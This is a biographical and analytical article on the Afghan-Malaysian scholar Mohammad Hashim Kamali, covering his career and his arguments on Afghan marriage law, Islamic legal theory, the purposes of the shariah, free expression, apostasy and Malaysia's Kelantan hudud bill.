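# Mohammad Hashim Kamali: Career and Works of a Scholar of Islamic Law

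## Legal education in Kabul and London, and first academic work, 1944–1985

Mohammad Hashim Kamali (born 7 February 1944) is an Afghan scholar of Islamic law who has worked in Malaysia since 1985. He is best known for writing *Principles of Islamic Jurisprudence*, an English textbook on how Muslim jurists derive legal rules, and for serving as the founding chief executive of the International Institute of Advanced Islamic Studies (IAIS) Malaysia in Kuala Lumpur. Universities across the English-speaking world teach from his books. In much of his writing, he argues that Islamic law contains the means of its own reform.

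Four Arabic terms recur in that writing. The shariah is, in Muslim belief, the way of life and law that God laid down. Muslims know it chiefly from the Qur'an and the example of the Prophet Muhammad (the sunnah). Fiqh is the body of detailed rules that human jurists have worked out from those sources. Usul al-fiqh is Islamic legal theory, which covers which sources count and how a jurist may derive a rule from them. Ijtihad is a qualified jurist's own reasoning from the sources to a rule.

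Polygamy illustrates the difference between shariah, fiqh and usul al-fiqh. Qur'an 4:3 allows a man up to four wives but limits him to one if he fears he cannot treat them justly. According to Qur'an 4:129, men can never treat their wives with equal justice, however much they want to. Classical jurists generally took the first verse to be about maintenance and time, which a man can divide fairly, and the second to be about affection, which he cannot, so they kept the permission. Some modern jurists read the verses together and argue that if the permission depends on justice, and men cannot achieve it, a legislature may restrict or ban second marriages. Both groups interpret the same revealed text, which belongs to the shariah. The rules they derive from it are fiqh, and whether one verse may limit the other in this way is a question of usul al-fiqh.

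### Kabul

Kamali comes from Nangarhar, a province in eastern Afghanistan, and studied law and political science at Kabul University. He graduated with first-class honours in 1965, according to the biography *Mohammad Hashim Kamali* from the International Center for Law and Religion Studies (ICLRS). Before graduating, he translated two college textbooks on Islamic law from Dari into Pashto, Afghanistan's two main languages. Kabul University Press published them in 1963 and 1964, according to the publication list in ConstitutionNet's *Mohammed Hashim Kamali*. For his degree, he wrote an unpublished monograph in Dari on the right of ownership in Islam.

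He then spent two years as a public prosecutor with the Afghan Ministry of Justice. The ICLRS biography gives no dates for the post but lists it after his graduation and before his move to London in 1969. In 1970 Kamali published an article on the duties of a *saranwal*, the Afghan word for a public prosecutor, in *Qada*, the monthly of the Supreme Court in Kabul. The article is consistent with his having held the post, but it is weaker evidence than the biography because he could have written it without having been a prosecutor, and he was a student abroad by then.

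### London

His first London degree was an LLM (master's in law) in comparative law. Some biographies place it at the London School of Economics (LSE), while others, including the Berkley Center's *Mohammad Hashim Kamali*, list the University of London. Both can be correct, because the LSE was a college of the University of London and its students received the university's degrees.

Kamali took his doctorate at another college, the School of Oriental and African Studies (SOAS). SOAS dates his thesis, *Matrimonial Problems of Islamic Law in Contemporary Afghanistan*, to 1975, a year before his London period ends in most biographies. N. J. Coulson, a leading English historian of Islamic law, supervised the thesis, and the British Council paid for three years of research. Richard and Nancy Tapper also read the text and suggested improvements. Nancy Tapper did fieldwork on marriage among the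 Durrani Pashtuns in the same decade, and the thesis likewise considers what families did as well as what the manuals prescribed.

It covers extravagant wedding costs, child marriage, polygamy and divorce. Afghan courts still decided all of these by the law of the Hanafi school, one of the four Sunni schools of law, in more or less its medieval form. Kamali attributed this largely to the 1929 revolt that forced King Amanullah from the throne. Amanullah, who had reigned since 1919, had issued modernising codes known as nizamnamas, which banned child marriage and strictly limited polygamy. Later governments feared another revolt and kept to safer matters such as registration and the price of weddings. Kamali thought most of Amanullah's reforms were sound but poorly administered. He blamed the revolt partly on the clergy, but also on a weak army, divided loyalties at the top, the king's short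 temper, and provocations such as moving the weekly holiday from Friday to Thursday.

The harder problem was that if law is the command of God, a parliament cannot simply rewrite it to suit the times. Kamali argued that reformers must find their justification inside the shariah, and he described three doctrines that modern legislators had used to do this.

Under siyasa, or policy, a ruler may decide how courts administer the shariah. He may set procedure and rules of evidence and limit the kinds of claims courts can hear, as long as he breaks none of the shariah's substantive rules.

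Takhayyur, or selection, lets a lawmaker choose among opinions that jurists already hold. He may take a minority view from his own school or the main view of another, as many Hanafi countries did when they adopted judicial divorce from the Maliki school. He may also rely on a single early jurist against all four schools. Reformers who opposed child marriage, for example, cited Ibn Shubrama, who held that nobody could contract minors in compulsory marriage. Finally, he may combine parts of several opinions into a rule that none of the original jurists held.

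When selecting among existing juristic opinions fails, reformers can turn to ijtihad, or independent legal reasoning. Kamali followed the common account of the time, which historians have since disputed, that jurists treated the "door of ijtihad" as closed from about the tenth century. He saw it reopening in modern limits on polygamy and on a husband's power to divorce his wife by his own declaration. Critics called such measures too radical to fit the established law. He replied that the reformers had kept to the basic principles of the shariah, and that only bold steps could close the gap between the law and social needs. But a legislature that may take any opinion from any jurist and combine parts of different opinions needs some rule about when to stop, and his reply does not supply one.

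### McGill and *Law in Afghanistan*

From 1976 to 1979, Kamali worked for the BBC in Reading, in what ICLRS describes as broadcasting support. He was then assistant professor at McGill University's Institute of Islamic Studies in Montreal from 1979 to 1984, and spent a further year as a research associate with the Canada Council. His 1984 article in *The Muslim World*, on Muslim interpretations of the Qur'anic verse 2:228 and women's rights in divorce, continued the concerns of his thesis.

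Brill of Leiden published Kamali's first book, *Law in Afghanistan*, in 1985. The 265-page study covers the country's constitutions, marriage law and judiciary. Its marriage chapters return to the subjects of his thesis, which also included a long appendix on the courts.

The three subjects all bear on which law an Afghan judge applies first. Kamali had explained in the thesis that Hanafi fiqh was on the whole supreme under the constitution of 1931. The constitution of 1964 put statute first, defining a law as a resolution passed by both houses of parliament and authorised by the king. Hanafi law applied where no statute existed, and a single system of national courts replaced the division between administrative and shariah courts. The republic established by the coup of 1973 kept this order. Parliament therefore had the formal power to change the marriage law from 1964, but it used that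 power very little. The Marriage Law of 1971 took four years to pass, and critics attacked it almost at once for leaving the old problems unsolved.

No constitution or statute recognised tribal custom as a source of law, although a court could draw on acceptable customs when trying to reconcile the parties to a civil dispute. In practice, custom often came first. The book listed four ways an Afghan man might acquire a wife: he could inherit a widow, exchange brides with another family, receive a woman as compensation for a crime, or pay a bride price. The German scholar Irene Schneider (2007), in *Recent Developments in Afghan Family Law*, pointed out that Islamic law accepts none of the first three.

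The bride price, *walwar* in Pashto, is easily confused with the dower, *mahr*. Islamic law requires a groom to give dower to his wife as her own property, partly to provide some security if he divorces her or dies. Walwar goes to the head of her household. Kamali found that educated Afghans disapproved of walwar, while tribesmen saw it as a mark of status. The table draws on Schneider's article, which cites Kamali's book throughout.

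| Practice | Islamic law | Afghan statute | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bride price (walwar) | Requires dower, which belongs to the wife | Decree No. 7 (1978): up to three years in prison | Families paid heavily in 2005, above all in Kandahar and Paktia |
| Marrying a widow to her husband's kin against her will | Qur'an 4:19 forbids it | Marriage Law of 1971 requires her consent | The custom survived, especially among Pashtuns |
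| Exchange of brides | Unacceptable, since each wife must receive dower | Civil Code forbids it | It continued in 2005 |
| Child marriage | Classical jurists allow it on a guardian's authority | Civil Code: 16 for girls, 18 for boys | It was still common in 2005 |

A reformer could cite Islamic law against the first three customary practices, but classical fiqh itself permitted child marriage.

### Child marriage from 1921 to 1978

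Under classical Hanafi law, a father or grandfather acting as guardian can contract a child's marriage without the child's consent, a power called *ijbar*. Amanullah's marriage code of 1921 overrode that power and prohibited the marriage of minors, setting thirteen as the lowest age of majority for both sexes. Kamali traced what became of the law in detail in his thesis and devoted more than twenty pages of the book to the same subject.

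The ban lasted three years. In 1924 the Mongal tribe rebelled in the south, and King Amanullah called a grand council of more than seven hundred members to rally support. Religious leaders used the council to reopen the marriage code. Amanullah defended the ban on social grounds. He described cases in which two men each claimed that a girl's father, now dead, had promised her to him in infancy, and the lawsuit left them enemies. Several of his opponents accepted all this and still wanted the ban lifted.

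Their debate was an exercise in usul al-fiqh. One leader said that some scholars thought child marriage commendable, since the Prophet had married A'isha while she was a minor. A scholar named Waseh defended the ban, arguing that child marriage was merely permitted and that a ruler could oblige people to refrain from something permitted. A mullah objected that no ruler may forbid what is commendable. Waseh answered that some of what the Prophet did was ordinary human conduct and set no legal precedent. A judge then argued that no ruler could interfere with the power of fathers and grandfathers to arrange such marriages, because God had granted it to them on account of their natural love for their children. Kamali sided with Waseh, whose reply he called apt.

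Waseh lost, and the king could not insist. The revised code of 1924 made child marriage lawful again but advised against it. A child could reject the marriage on reaching majority only if a relative other than the father or grandfather had arranged it.

Parliament returned to the subject indirectly in 1960. The new Marriage Law set the age of marriage at fifteen but did not ban earlier unions outright. Under Article 5, courts would hear no claim about a marriage that lacked an official deed. A child marriage could thus remain valid under the shariah, but the husband could not enforce it in court. Siyasa gives a ruler the power to limit what judges may hear, and using this power let parliament avoid a conflict with Hanafi doctrine.

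The courts applied this rule in *Mohammad Hussein v. Pakeeza*. Hussein told a court in Farah province that Pakeeza's father had contracted her to him in marriage in 1960, when she was three, for a dower of 30,000 afghanis, which Hussein had paid. She was now an adult and refused to live as his wife. When Hussein could not produce a marriage deed, the court declined to hear his claim. An appeal court and then the Court of Cassation upheld the decision.

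Pakeeza won her freedom because Hussein had no marriage deed. No court ruled that a three-year-old cannot be married. Article 18 of the same law accepted a deed obtained by a guardian, so Hussein would have had a case if he had held one. The rule also had no effect on families who never went to court. Schneider reports that hardly anyone was registering marriages in 2005. In that situation Article 5 can also harm an adult wife, who may struggle without a deed to prove the marriage on which her own rights depend. An amendment eased this problem by letting courts hear a claim without a deed if the couple had a child.

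The Marxist government that seized power in 1978 issued Decree No. 7, which set a prison term of six months to three years for marrying off a girl under sixteen or a boy under eighteen, but most Afghans ignored it.

Kamali, who by then had helped to review his country's 2004 constitution, returned to this history in a 2016 article, *Matrimony and Women's Rights in the Afghan Civil Code 1976*. He blamed weak enforcement partly on the jirgas, local councils of tribal and religious notables that apply a mixture of custom and shariah and often resist statute. He also blamed the legislators, because only the code of 1921 and the decree of 1978 punished child marriage, and the laws in between were inconsistent, sometimes rejecting custom and sometimes approving it. This describes the statutes fairly but does not fit the outcome well, since the two punitive laws fared worst, while the evasive law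 of 1960 at least gave Pakeeza a defence.

Schneider wrote that little research on Afghan law had followed Kamali's *Law in Afghanistan*, and she asked whether its list of the four ways to acquire a wife still held after more than twenty years of upheaval. A fact-finding mission for the Max Planck Institute in Hamburg conducted some 200 interviews between December 2004 and March 2005 and found that bride price, exchange marriage and the giving of girls to settle feuds were all still in use. Kamali belonged to the project's team, so this was not a fully independent check on his work. The interviewees were judges, prosecutors and law lecturers, who could say that a practice survived in their province but not how many families followed it.

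## Teaching in Malaysia and the books on legal theory and the purposes of the law, 1985–2006

Kamali moved to Malaysia in 1985 to teach at the International Islamic University Malaysia (IIUM). ICLRS lists him as professor of Islamic law and jurisprudence there until 2004, then as dean of IIUM's International Institute of Islamic Thought and Civilisation (ISTAC) until 2006. His London thesis had left open what would stop a legislature from picking whatever juristic opinion suited it. In Malaysia he turned to usul al-fiqh, the discipline that sets such limits, and asked whether jurists had set them correctly.

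### *Principles of Islamic Jurisprudence*

Kamali first thought of writing a textbook in early 1980, while he was teaching postgraduates at McGill. Most English books on Islamic law covered its history or surveyed its rules, but contained little on how jurists derive them. This gap mattered more at IIUM, where every law student took usul al-fiqh as a core subject. Pelanduk Publications of Kuala Lumpur published the textbook, *Principles of Islamic Jurisprudence*, in 1989. The Islamic Texts Society in Cambridge published a revised edition in 1991 and an expanded one in 2003.

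The book keeps the order of the Arabic textbooks. The Qur'an comes first and the sunna second, followed by several chapters on how to read them, for example when a command creates a duty and when it only recommends something. Consensus (ijma) comes next, which classical jurists defined as the unanimous agreement of all qualified jurists of one period after the Prophet's death. Analogy (qiyas) follows, and extends a rule from a case in the texts to a new one. Al-Shafi'i (died 820), whom Kamali regards as the founder of the discipline, set out these four sources, and most Sunni jurists accepted them. The later chapters cover sources on which the schools disagree, including the opinions of the Prophet's Companions, custom, istihsan (juristic preference) and maslaha (public benefit). The order matters in practice because a jurist may try analogy only when he finds no answer in the Qur'an, the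 sunna or consensus.

The Qur'an forbids wine but does not mention narcotic drugs. Kamali uses this example to show the four parts of an analogy.

| Part | Arabic term | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| Original case | asl | Drinking wine, which Qur'an 5:90 forbids |
| New case | far' | Taking drugs |
| Effective cause | 'illa | Both intoxicate |
| Ruling | hukm | Prohibition, which now covers drugs as well |

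The effective cause is usually the hard part, because the text may not state it, and the jurist then has to infer it. If he decided that God forbade wine because it comes from grapes, the analogy with drugs would fail.

Other conditions also limit analogy. A jurist may not extend an exception. The Prophet once accepted the word of a man named Khuzayma as equal to that of two witnesses, but no judge may do the same for someone else he trusts. A jurist also may not reason by analogy about the number of prostrations in prayer, since only God knows the reason for it. Criminal law restricts analogy too, so a judge cannot simply give a hashish user the penalty for drinking wine. Yet Kamali reports that the Companion Ali arrived at eighty lashes for drinking by comparing it with slander, to which drunkenness can lead. Jurists dispute whether the Companions ever agreed on that figure, but the story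 suggests that early Muslims used analogy more freely than the later rules allow.

By March 1991 several IIUM faculties were recommending the book to students. In the preface to the third edition, Kamali wrote that many universities had made it a required text and that reviews had been mostly favourable. He didn't say how many universities, but the four Malaysian reprints between 1997 and 2002 that ConstitutionNet lists are consistent with steady classroom use. One reviewer asked why the chapter on ijtihad came last, and Kamali replied that Arabic textbooks often put it there because the rest of the discipline prepares a jurist to practise it. Another found the ending abrupt, so Kamali added a conclusion. The businessman Mohammed Amin, who had met Kamali in 2010, reviewed the book for general readers on his website in 2011 and thought it probably the leading treatment of the subject in English.

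In *Defining Islamic Statehood* (2015), the American imam Feisal Abdul Rauf called Kamali "the most widely read living author on Islamic law in the English language". Kamali had served on the panel of scholars that Rauf convened for the project behind the book, so the description is a colleague's praise rather than a measure of readership.

### Faults in the inherited theory

Kamali thought a textbook was a poor place for contentious opinions and made his fuller case for reform elsewhere. His longest statement of that case is the 1996 article *Methodological Issues in Islamic Jurisprudence*. He returned to the subject in a June 2000 lecture, *Issues in the Legal Theory of USUL and Prospects for Reform*, and published an article under the same title in 2001.

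Part of his complaint is that jurists had worked out much of the law before anyone wrote down a theory of how to derive it. The theory took shape in the early ninth century, when the great age of ijtihad was closer to its end than its beginning. Later jurists mostly practised taqlid (following an earlier authority without re-examining his evidence). They studied legal theory to defend the rules they already had.

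In Kamali's account, politics made this worse. The caliphs favoured a large role for reason because it would let them legislate, and the jurists wanted to keep that power from them. He reads al-Shafi'i's decision to equate ijtihad with analogy partly as an attempt to limit the caliphs' power, since a ruler has less discretion if every new rule must follow from a text. The jurists kept control of the theory but lost touch with government. Their definition of consensus gives rulers no part in it, although the Qur'an tells believers to consult one another and to obey those in authority.

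He gave most space to what he called the time-space factor. The Qur'an was revealed over 23 years, and some later verses replaced earlier ones as the Muslims grew from a minority in Mecca into a governing community in Medina. The Companions also adjusted rulings as circumstances changed. The Prophet had declined to fix prices, but the caliph Umar and leading scholars of Medina later approved price controls to protect the public. Umar also stopped paying the share of alms that the Qur'an assigns to influential people whose support Islam needed, reasoning that Islam no longer needed their support.

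Kamali argued that classical theory never turned this practice into a method. Al-Shafi'i, for instance, observed that the Prophet had fought at least once a year and had accepted no truce longer than ten years, and advised Muslim rulers to do likewise. That may have suited an early Abbasid caliph, but al-Shafi'i offered it as a general rule. Other jurists held that one verse commanding war on idolaters had cancelled more than a hundred verses on mercy, forgiveness and peace. Kamali thought they had mistaken a response to particular circumstances for a permanent principle.

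He also borrowed a story from the Iraqi jurist Taha Jabir al-Alwani, who once told a congregation that they could pay the alms due at the end of Ramadan in cash. The next day an angry scholar came to the mosque with barley, corn and a measuring cup and began handing out grain, as the Prophet had instructed. The story is less damaging to classical law than Kamali supposed, because Hanafi jurists had accepted cash for centuries.

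Cases like this support a different diagnosis, that jurists failed to use the flexibility of the classical theory. Hatem al-Haj argues this in the Yaqeen Institute's *Shariah in Today's World* (2019). He concedes that some majority positions on ijtihad caused stagnation, but he considers the theory solid and recommends gradual renewal over an overhaul. Al-Haj was addressing reformers in general. Kamali's view was closer to his than the list of complaints suggests, since Kamali criticised the Saudi scholar AbdulHamid AbuSulayman for dismissing the old theory instead of repairing it from within.

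### Istihsan and maslaha

Kamali thought istihsan could help judges in particular. It allows a jurist to set aside an established rule, or the result of strict analogy, for a solution that is fairer or better supported. He wrote about it in a chapter of *Principles*, a short book in 1997 and an article in 2004.

Kamali took his own example from the law of evidence. Classical jurists agreed that witnesses should testify aloud before the judge, and they ranked this above documents and even confessions because they thought it the surest way to the truth. Kamali pointed out that photographs, sound recordings and laboratory tests can now be at least as reliable. He argued that a judge should be able to prefer these newer methods, since the law requires oral testimony only as a means of establishing the truth.

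Al-Shafi'i had rejected istihsan as arbitrary lawmaking. The Hanafis, who used it most, answered that a jurist who departs from a rule needs a reason, such as a text, a necessity or a better analogy, that is stronger than the reason for keeping it. Kamali accepted their definition but emphasized fairness, and he called his chapter "Istihsan, or Equity in Islamic Law". Equity in English law is the body of principles the Court of Chancery used to soften the common law.

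John Makdisi, in *A Reality Check on Istihsan as a Method of Islamic Legal Reasoning*, considers that comparison mistaken. Drawing on the classical manuals, he defines istihsan as preferring a recognised source of law to an analogy, or a stronger analogy to a weaker one. He was criticising certain Western scholars, and Kamali had already warned that the two ideas are not identical, since istihsan claims no authority above the shariah. The disagreement still affects the example of evidence. On Makdisi's definition, a judge who prefers a laboratory test must name a source or analogy that outranks the rule on oral testimony, whereas Kamali thought it enough to cite the rule's own purpose.

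Kamali thought maslaha suited legislators better than istihsan did. Istihsan makes exceptions to existing law, whereas maslaha can support a new general rule where no text settles the matter. In the title of a 1988 article, he asked whether Muslims were neglecting maslaha, and he later relied on it to defend futures trading.

Kamali also wanted looser analogies. Most jurists base the ban on wine on intoxication, which anyone can observe and which varies little from case to case. The underlying reason for the ban (its *hikma*) is that wine impairs the mind. Maliki and Hanbali jurists let an analogy rest directly on the *hikma*, and Kamali leaned toward their view. On that view, a jurist could forbid a substance that slowly destroyed the memory without making anyone drunk.

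Basing analogies on the benefit behind a rule makes the law less certain. Al-Ghazali (died 1111) had explained that jurists turned to the effective cause because that benefit may be hidden. Wider analogies may also produce more prohibitions. Kamali disliked that result, and he criticised later jurists for banning useful transactions on doubtful analogies when the law presumes that things are permissible. He therefore wanted jurists to use analogy generously to develop the law and sparingly to forbid things. This leaves a good deal to the judge's outlook, and Kamali admitted that the jurist's attitude and vision largely determine what analogy can contribute.

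### Bringing ijtihad into government

Modern judges have to apply statutes, and many constitutions forbid them to create crimes by analogy. Kamali concluded that better doctrines would achieve little unless officials could use them, so ijtihad needed a place in the state. He supported the Egyptian jurist Abd al-Wahhab Khallaf's proposal that governments certify qualified jurists, and the philosopher Muhammad Iqbal's plan for legislative assemblies to take over ijtihad and consensus, with jurists working beside experts in other fields. Individual scholars would remain free to form their own opinions.

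Consensus would then mean the agreement of a representative majority. Kamali thought the classical requirement of unanimity had made consensus unusable, since nobody could list all the qualified jurists, let alone show that they agreed.

S. M. Yusuf had objected to Iqbal's plan, arguing that jurists earn recognition over many years and that election campaigns and official certificates are no substitute. He feared that politicians would capture the process. Kamali replied in *Principles* that Islamic tradition credits the community with sound collective judgement, so one should trust it to elect people who will honour its conscience. This answer is weak, given that Kamali himself had described how jurists built the old theory to stop rulers from bending the law. He did add one real condition from Mahmud Shaltut, a former head of Cairo's al-Azhar, that everyone who takes part in reaching consensus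 must be free to speak.

Kamali also rearranged the sources to match. He started from five headings by the Egyptian scholar Jamal al-Din Atiyya and reduced them to three:

- **Transmitted sources:** the Qur'an, the sunna, earlier revealed laws and the opinions of the Companions, which persuade but do not bind.
- **Ordinances of those in authority:** consensus and all forms of ijtihad, including analogy, istihsan and maslaha.
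- **Existing conditions:** custom, and the presumption that a state of affairs continues until someone shows otherwise. A court presumes an accused person innocent on this basis.

The 2003 edition of *Principles* has a new final chapter on the reform of legal theory. Kamali dropped Atiyya's separate heading for reason because ijtihad already covered it and Atiyya had not explained how reason would relate to revelation. Under the three headings, public authorities share in ijtihad, which is no longer mainly the work of private scholars. A legislature would still need some way to tell a genuine public benefit from a convenient one, and to choose between benefits that conflict. Kamali looked for this in the maqasid, the purposes that jurists believe the shariah serves.

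### The purposes of the law

The Qur'an gives reasons for many of its rules. It prescribes just retaliation to preserve life (2:179) and the distribution of certain wealth to keep it from circulating only among the rich (59:7). Jurists built a theory of the law's purposes from such passages, but Kamali found that even respected textbooks of usul al-fiqh often left it out. He set out the theory in a 1999 article in *Islamic Studies*, which he revised in 2008 as the booklet *Maqasid al-Shariah Made Simple*.

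Al-Juwayni (died 1085) was probably the first to sort the purposes into three ranks, and his pupil al-Ghazali wrote that the law must protect five essentials above everything else.

| Rank | If people lack it | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Essentials (daruriyyat) | Social order collapses | Faith, life, lineage, intellect, property |
| Needs (hajiyyat) | They suffer hardship, but order survives | Shorter prayers for travellers, leasing, divorce |
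| Refinements (tahsiniyyat) | Conduct falls short of its best | Clean clothes for prayer, gentle speech, voluntary charity |

When two interests conflict, a jurist gives up the lower to save the higher. If neither is clearly greater, he puts preventing harm before gaining a benefit. An interest's rank also changes with circumstances. Leasing becomes an essential for a whole society, though an individual can live without it. Kindness to animals is normally a refinement, but Kamali would treat it as an essential when an animal is dying and someone can save it.

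The simplest way to identify a purpose of the law is to find a text that states it or a command that plainly implies it. Literalist jurists of the Zahiri school accepted only this method. Most others also considered the reasons behind a text, and al-Shatibi (died 1388) added induction. He observed that although no verse declares that God made the law for people's benefit, so many passages indicate it that together they leave no doubt. Kamali compared this to learning a friend's character over years of company, which reveals more than any single act.

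Early writers derived the five essentials largely from the hudud, the fixed punishments. They included property because theft has a fixed penalty, for example, and intellect because drinking has one. Al-Qarafi (died 1285) added honour because slander also has a fixed penalty. Ibn Taymiyya (died 1328) dropped the idea of a closed list and included such things as keeping contracts and respecting neighbours' rights. In modern times Yusuf al-Qaradawi added social welfare, freedom, dignity and human fraternity. Kamali proposed adding economic development and research in science and technology.

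He defended these two by arguing that they determine the Muslim community's standing in the world, and he accepted that the list would depend partly on the priorities of each age. This was an argument from policy, and he did not gather the texts that al-Shatibi's induction would require.

Kamali suggested several signs for judging how important a purpose is, including the clarity of the text, the number of people who benefit, the severity of the punishment for violating it, and how often the Qur'an and the reports of the Prophet repeat it. These signs can conflict. He counts the ban on wine as protection for the intellect, one of the five essentials, but elsewhere in the booklet he reasons that the lighter penalty for drinking places the value behind the ban in the second rank.

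If a jurist can add purposes as the times require and has some freedom in ranking them, he may be able to justify almost any rule he already favours. The legal historian Wael Hallaq made a version of this objection in 1997. He argued that reformers who built law on public interest and necessity left revelation with little more than a nominal role, and that they had misunderstood al-Shatibi's theory. He was criticising purpose-based reform in general and a line of twentieth-century thinkers that included Khallaf and the Sudanese scholar Hasan Turabi. The objection also applies to Kamali, who was not Hallaq's target but drew on Khallaf and Turabi and relied heavily on al-Shatibi.

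A much older objection came from Ibn Hazm (died 1064), who thought it a transgression even to look for the causes of God's laws unless a text stated them. Kamali rejected this because it would rule out most analogy along with the purposes. But he took the danger of arbitrariness seriously and asked who could be sure that something was God's purpose if no text declared it.

As a first safeguard, Kamali distinguished definitive purposes, which have firm support, from speculative ones, on which jurists may disagree. If the two clash, the definitive purpose prevails. He also wanted groups to identify purposes, through collective ijtihad and consultation, so that one person's bias would count for less. A learned council could approve a purpose before lawmakers relied on it. He suggested that the council might be a standing committee of parliament, with members trained in the shariah and in other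 disciplines.

These measures would restrain an individual jurist more than a legislature. Kamali allowed either consensus or legislation to raise a purpose from speculative to definitive, so a parliament could pass a law in the name of a speculative purpose and make that purpose definitive by the same vote. The committee could not block such a law, because Kamali asked it only to verify and suggest purposes and gave it no veto.

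## Arguments on free expression, criminal punishment and finance, 1994–2002

Kamali applied his legal theory to disputed rules in *Freedom of Expression in Islam* (1994), *Punishment in Islamic Law* (1995) and *Islamic Commercial Law* (2000). In each book he opposed a position that most classical jurists had held, using much the same method. He separated what the Qur'an and the sunna lay down from what jurists had added, worked out the rule's purpose, and asked whether that purpose still applied.

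### Free speech and apostasy

Kamali found grounds for free speech in duties that Islam places on believers. One is hisba, the duty to command good and forbid evil, which is hard to fulfil without speaking. In a 1993 article on sedition he called hisba a right as well as a duty, and wrote that no government could abolish it altogether. A reader's summary of the book on Goodreads also lists sincere advice, consultation, ijtihad and the freedom to criticise. These grounds support a citizen who attacks a minister's policy more than someone who wants to say something frivolous or offensive, because a right that rests on a duty is most secure when the speaker is fulfilling that duty.

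Kamali accepted moral limits on expression, such as the ban on backbiting, and legal ones, including slander, blasphemy and sedition. The Arabic word for sedition, *fitna*, also means temptation, persecution and civil strife, so a government can interpret it broadly. The jurist Malik and many Hanbalis allowed the death penalty for spreading heresy or sedition, and Ibn Taymiyya thought a ruler could sometimes act before any harm occurred.

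Kamali countered them with the conduct of Ali, the fourth caliph. About eight thousand of Ali's followers, the Kharijites, broke with him because he had agreed to arbitration with a rival. Ali sent a Companion to reason with them, and about half came back. Ali told the others he would leave them alone if they avoided bloodshed, robbery and injustice. When someone brought Ali a man who had sworn to kill him, Ali ordered the man's release and asked, "Shall I kill him even though he has not killed me?" He went to war with the Kharijites only after they had turned to murder. Abu Hanifa likewise reserved the death penalty for rebels who took up arms.

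Kamali concluded from this that words amount to sedition only if they threaten the normal order of society or are likely to do so. An isolated opinion that influences nobody does not qualify. He added that the government's legitimacy may be in doubt, as with the Soviet-installed regimes that jailed their opponents in Afghanistan in the 1980s. He counted military coups among the most dangerous kinds of fitna in the twentieth century.

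Speech about religion and morals gets much less protection. Kamali wrote that freedom of expression does not extend to exposing believers to corrupt views that violate Islamic principles, and he supported restrictions on obscenity to protect the vulnerable. He also recounted how the caliph Umar banished a man who had committed no offence from Medina because his good looks tempted the women there. Jurists justified this as serving the public interest. The test for political dissent is therefore fairly clear, but a novelist has to guess what a judge will find corrupting. The book ends by discussing Muslim reactions to Salman Rushdie's novel *The Satanic Verses* and whether they were lawful under the shariah.

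Kamali kept blasphemy as an offence but wanted to separate it from apostasy, with which many jurists had merged it. The classical schools prescribed death for a man who left Islam, relying chiefly on a hadith (a report of the Prophet's words or deeds) in al-Bukhari's collection: "Whoever changes his religion, kill him." Kamali began with the Qur'an, which repeatedly condemns apostasy but sets no earthly penalty for it. Qur'an 4:137 refers to people who believe, disbelieve, believe again and disbelieve again, which would hardly be possible if the state executed them for first disbelieving.

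He then took the hadith to be about treason. In the Prophet's Medina, a man who abandoned Islam usually joined an enemy at war with it, and another hadith describes the offender as someone who leaves his religion and separates from the community. Kamali also found early support in Ibrahim al-Nakha'i and Sufyan al-Thawri, who held that one should keep inviting an apostate back to Islam and never put him to death. His opponents can reply that the hadith in al-Bukhari does not make treason a condition, and that the four Sunni schools knew both reports and still kept the penalty. The dispute continues, and the Iranian scholar Mohsen Kadivar puts the penalties for apostasy and blasphemy first among the six issues he discusses in *Free Speech and Critique of Religion in Contemporary Islam* (2023).

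The Islamic Texts Society published a revised edition in 1997 as the fourth volume of its series *Fundamental Rights and Liberties in Islam*. Kamali's 1999 books on human dignity and on freedom, equality and justice belong to the same series, which later grew to cover privacy, property, education and citizenship. He worked on the project in 2000–01 as a fellow of the Wissenschaftskolleg zu Berlin, an institute for advanced study, and presented it at a colloquium there on 6 February 2001. The next month, while the Taliban were destroying the Buddhas of Bamiyan, the *Berliner Zeitung* published his full-page article on the Taliban and religious images, which ConstitutionNet dates to 10–11 March.

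### The Kelantan hudud bill

Apostasy was also a capital offence in a bill that the legislature of Kelantan, a state in north-eastern Malaysia, passed in November 1993. The Islamic party PAS governed Kelantan and wanted the state's courts to impose the hudud on Muslims. The table compares the bill's main penalties with those in the Qur'an.

| Offence | Penalty in the bill | Penalty in the Qur'an |
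|---|---|---|
| Theft | Loss of the right hand for a first offence | Loss of a hand (5:38) |
| Highway robbery | Death, amputation or prison, depending on the harm done | Death, crucifixion, amputation or exile (5:33) |
| Sex outside marriage (zina) | Stoning for offenders who have been married; 100 lashes and a year in prison for others | 100 lashes (24:2) |
| False accusation of zina | 80 lashes | 80 lashes (24:4) |
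| Drinking alcohol | 40 to 80 lashes | None |
| Apostasy | Death after three days' chance to repent | None |

Kamali published *Punishment in Islamic Law* in response in 1995. According to the University Teknologi MARA library's summary, his main criticism was that the classical schools had kept the deterrent side of the Qur'anic provisions and neglected repentance and reform. He made the same argument again in *Principles and Philosophy of Punishment in Islamic Law*, an article he wrote after Malaysia's 2018 election.

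Kamali began with the phrase *hudud Allah*, "God's limits", which occurs fourteen times in the Qur'an and never means a punishment. Six of those occurrences are in a single passage on marriage and divorce. The Qur'an does prescribe penalties for four offences, but jurists raised the number to six and then seven by adding drinking, apostasy and armed rebellion. Kamali thought this expansion conflicted with the shariah's emphasis on keeping crimes and punishments few.

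The Qur'an also mentions repentance with each of the four. After the verse on theft, for example, it promises God's forgiveness to anyone who repents and makes amends. The leading schools allowed repentance to affect the penalty only if it came before the authorities learned of the offence. Kamali wanted judges to consider it at every stage, even after conviction. The fixed penalty would become a maximum, and a judge who believed the offender was sincere could reduce it or replace it with, for instance, probation or community service. He cited a case in which Umar pardoned a young thief after the boy's mother pleaded that it was his first offence.

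Kamali objected to the bill's rules of evidence because of their effect in rape cases. The bill required four adult male Muslim witnesses to prove zina but also treated an unmarried woman's pregnancy as evidence against her. A woman who became pregnant from rape could therefore be punished, while the man went free for lack of witnesses. Kamali pointed out that the rule on pregnancy came from the Maliki school and that most jurists rejected it. The rule also fits badly with a hadith he often relied on, under which judges should avoid the hudud wherever there is doubt, since pregnancy proves intercourse but not consent.

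PAS leaders defended the bill mainly by arguing that God had commanded these punishments, so a Muslim government had no right to withhold them. They added that the strict rules of proof would keep amputations and stonings rare. The appeal to strict proof does not answer Kamali's point about pregnancy, where the bill had relaxed the rules. On repentance, though, the classical position has stronger textual support than he allowed. Qur'an 5:34 spares robbers who repent before their capture, which suggests that later repentance is too late. The Prophet also had people stoned who had come forward and confessed, and he refused to spare a thief from a noble family, saying he would cut off his own daughter's hand if she stole.

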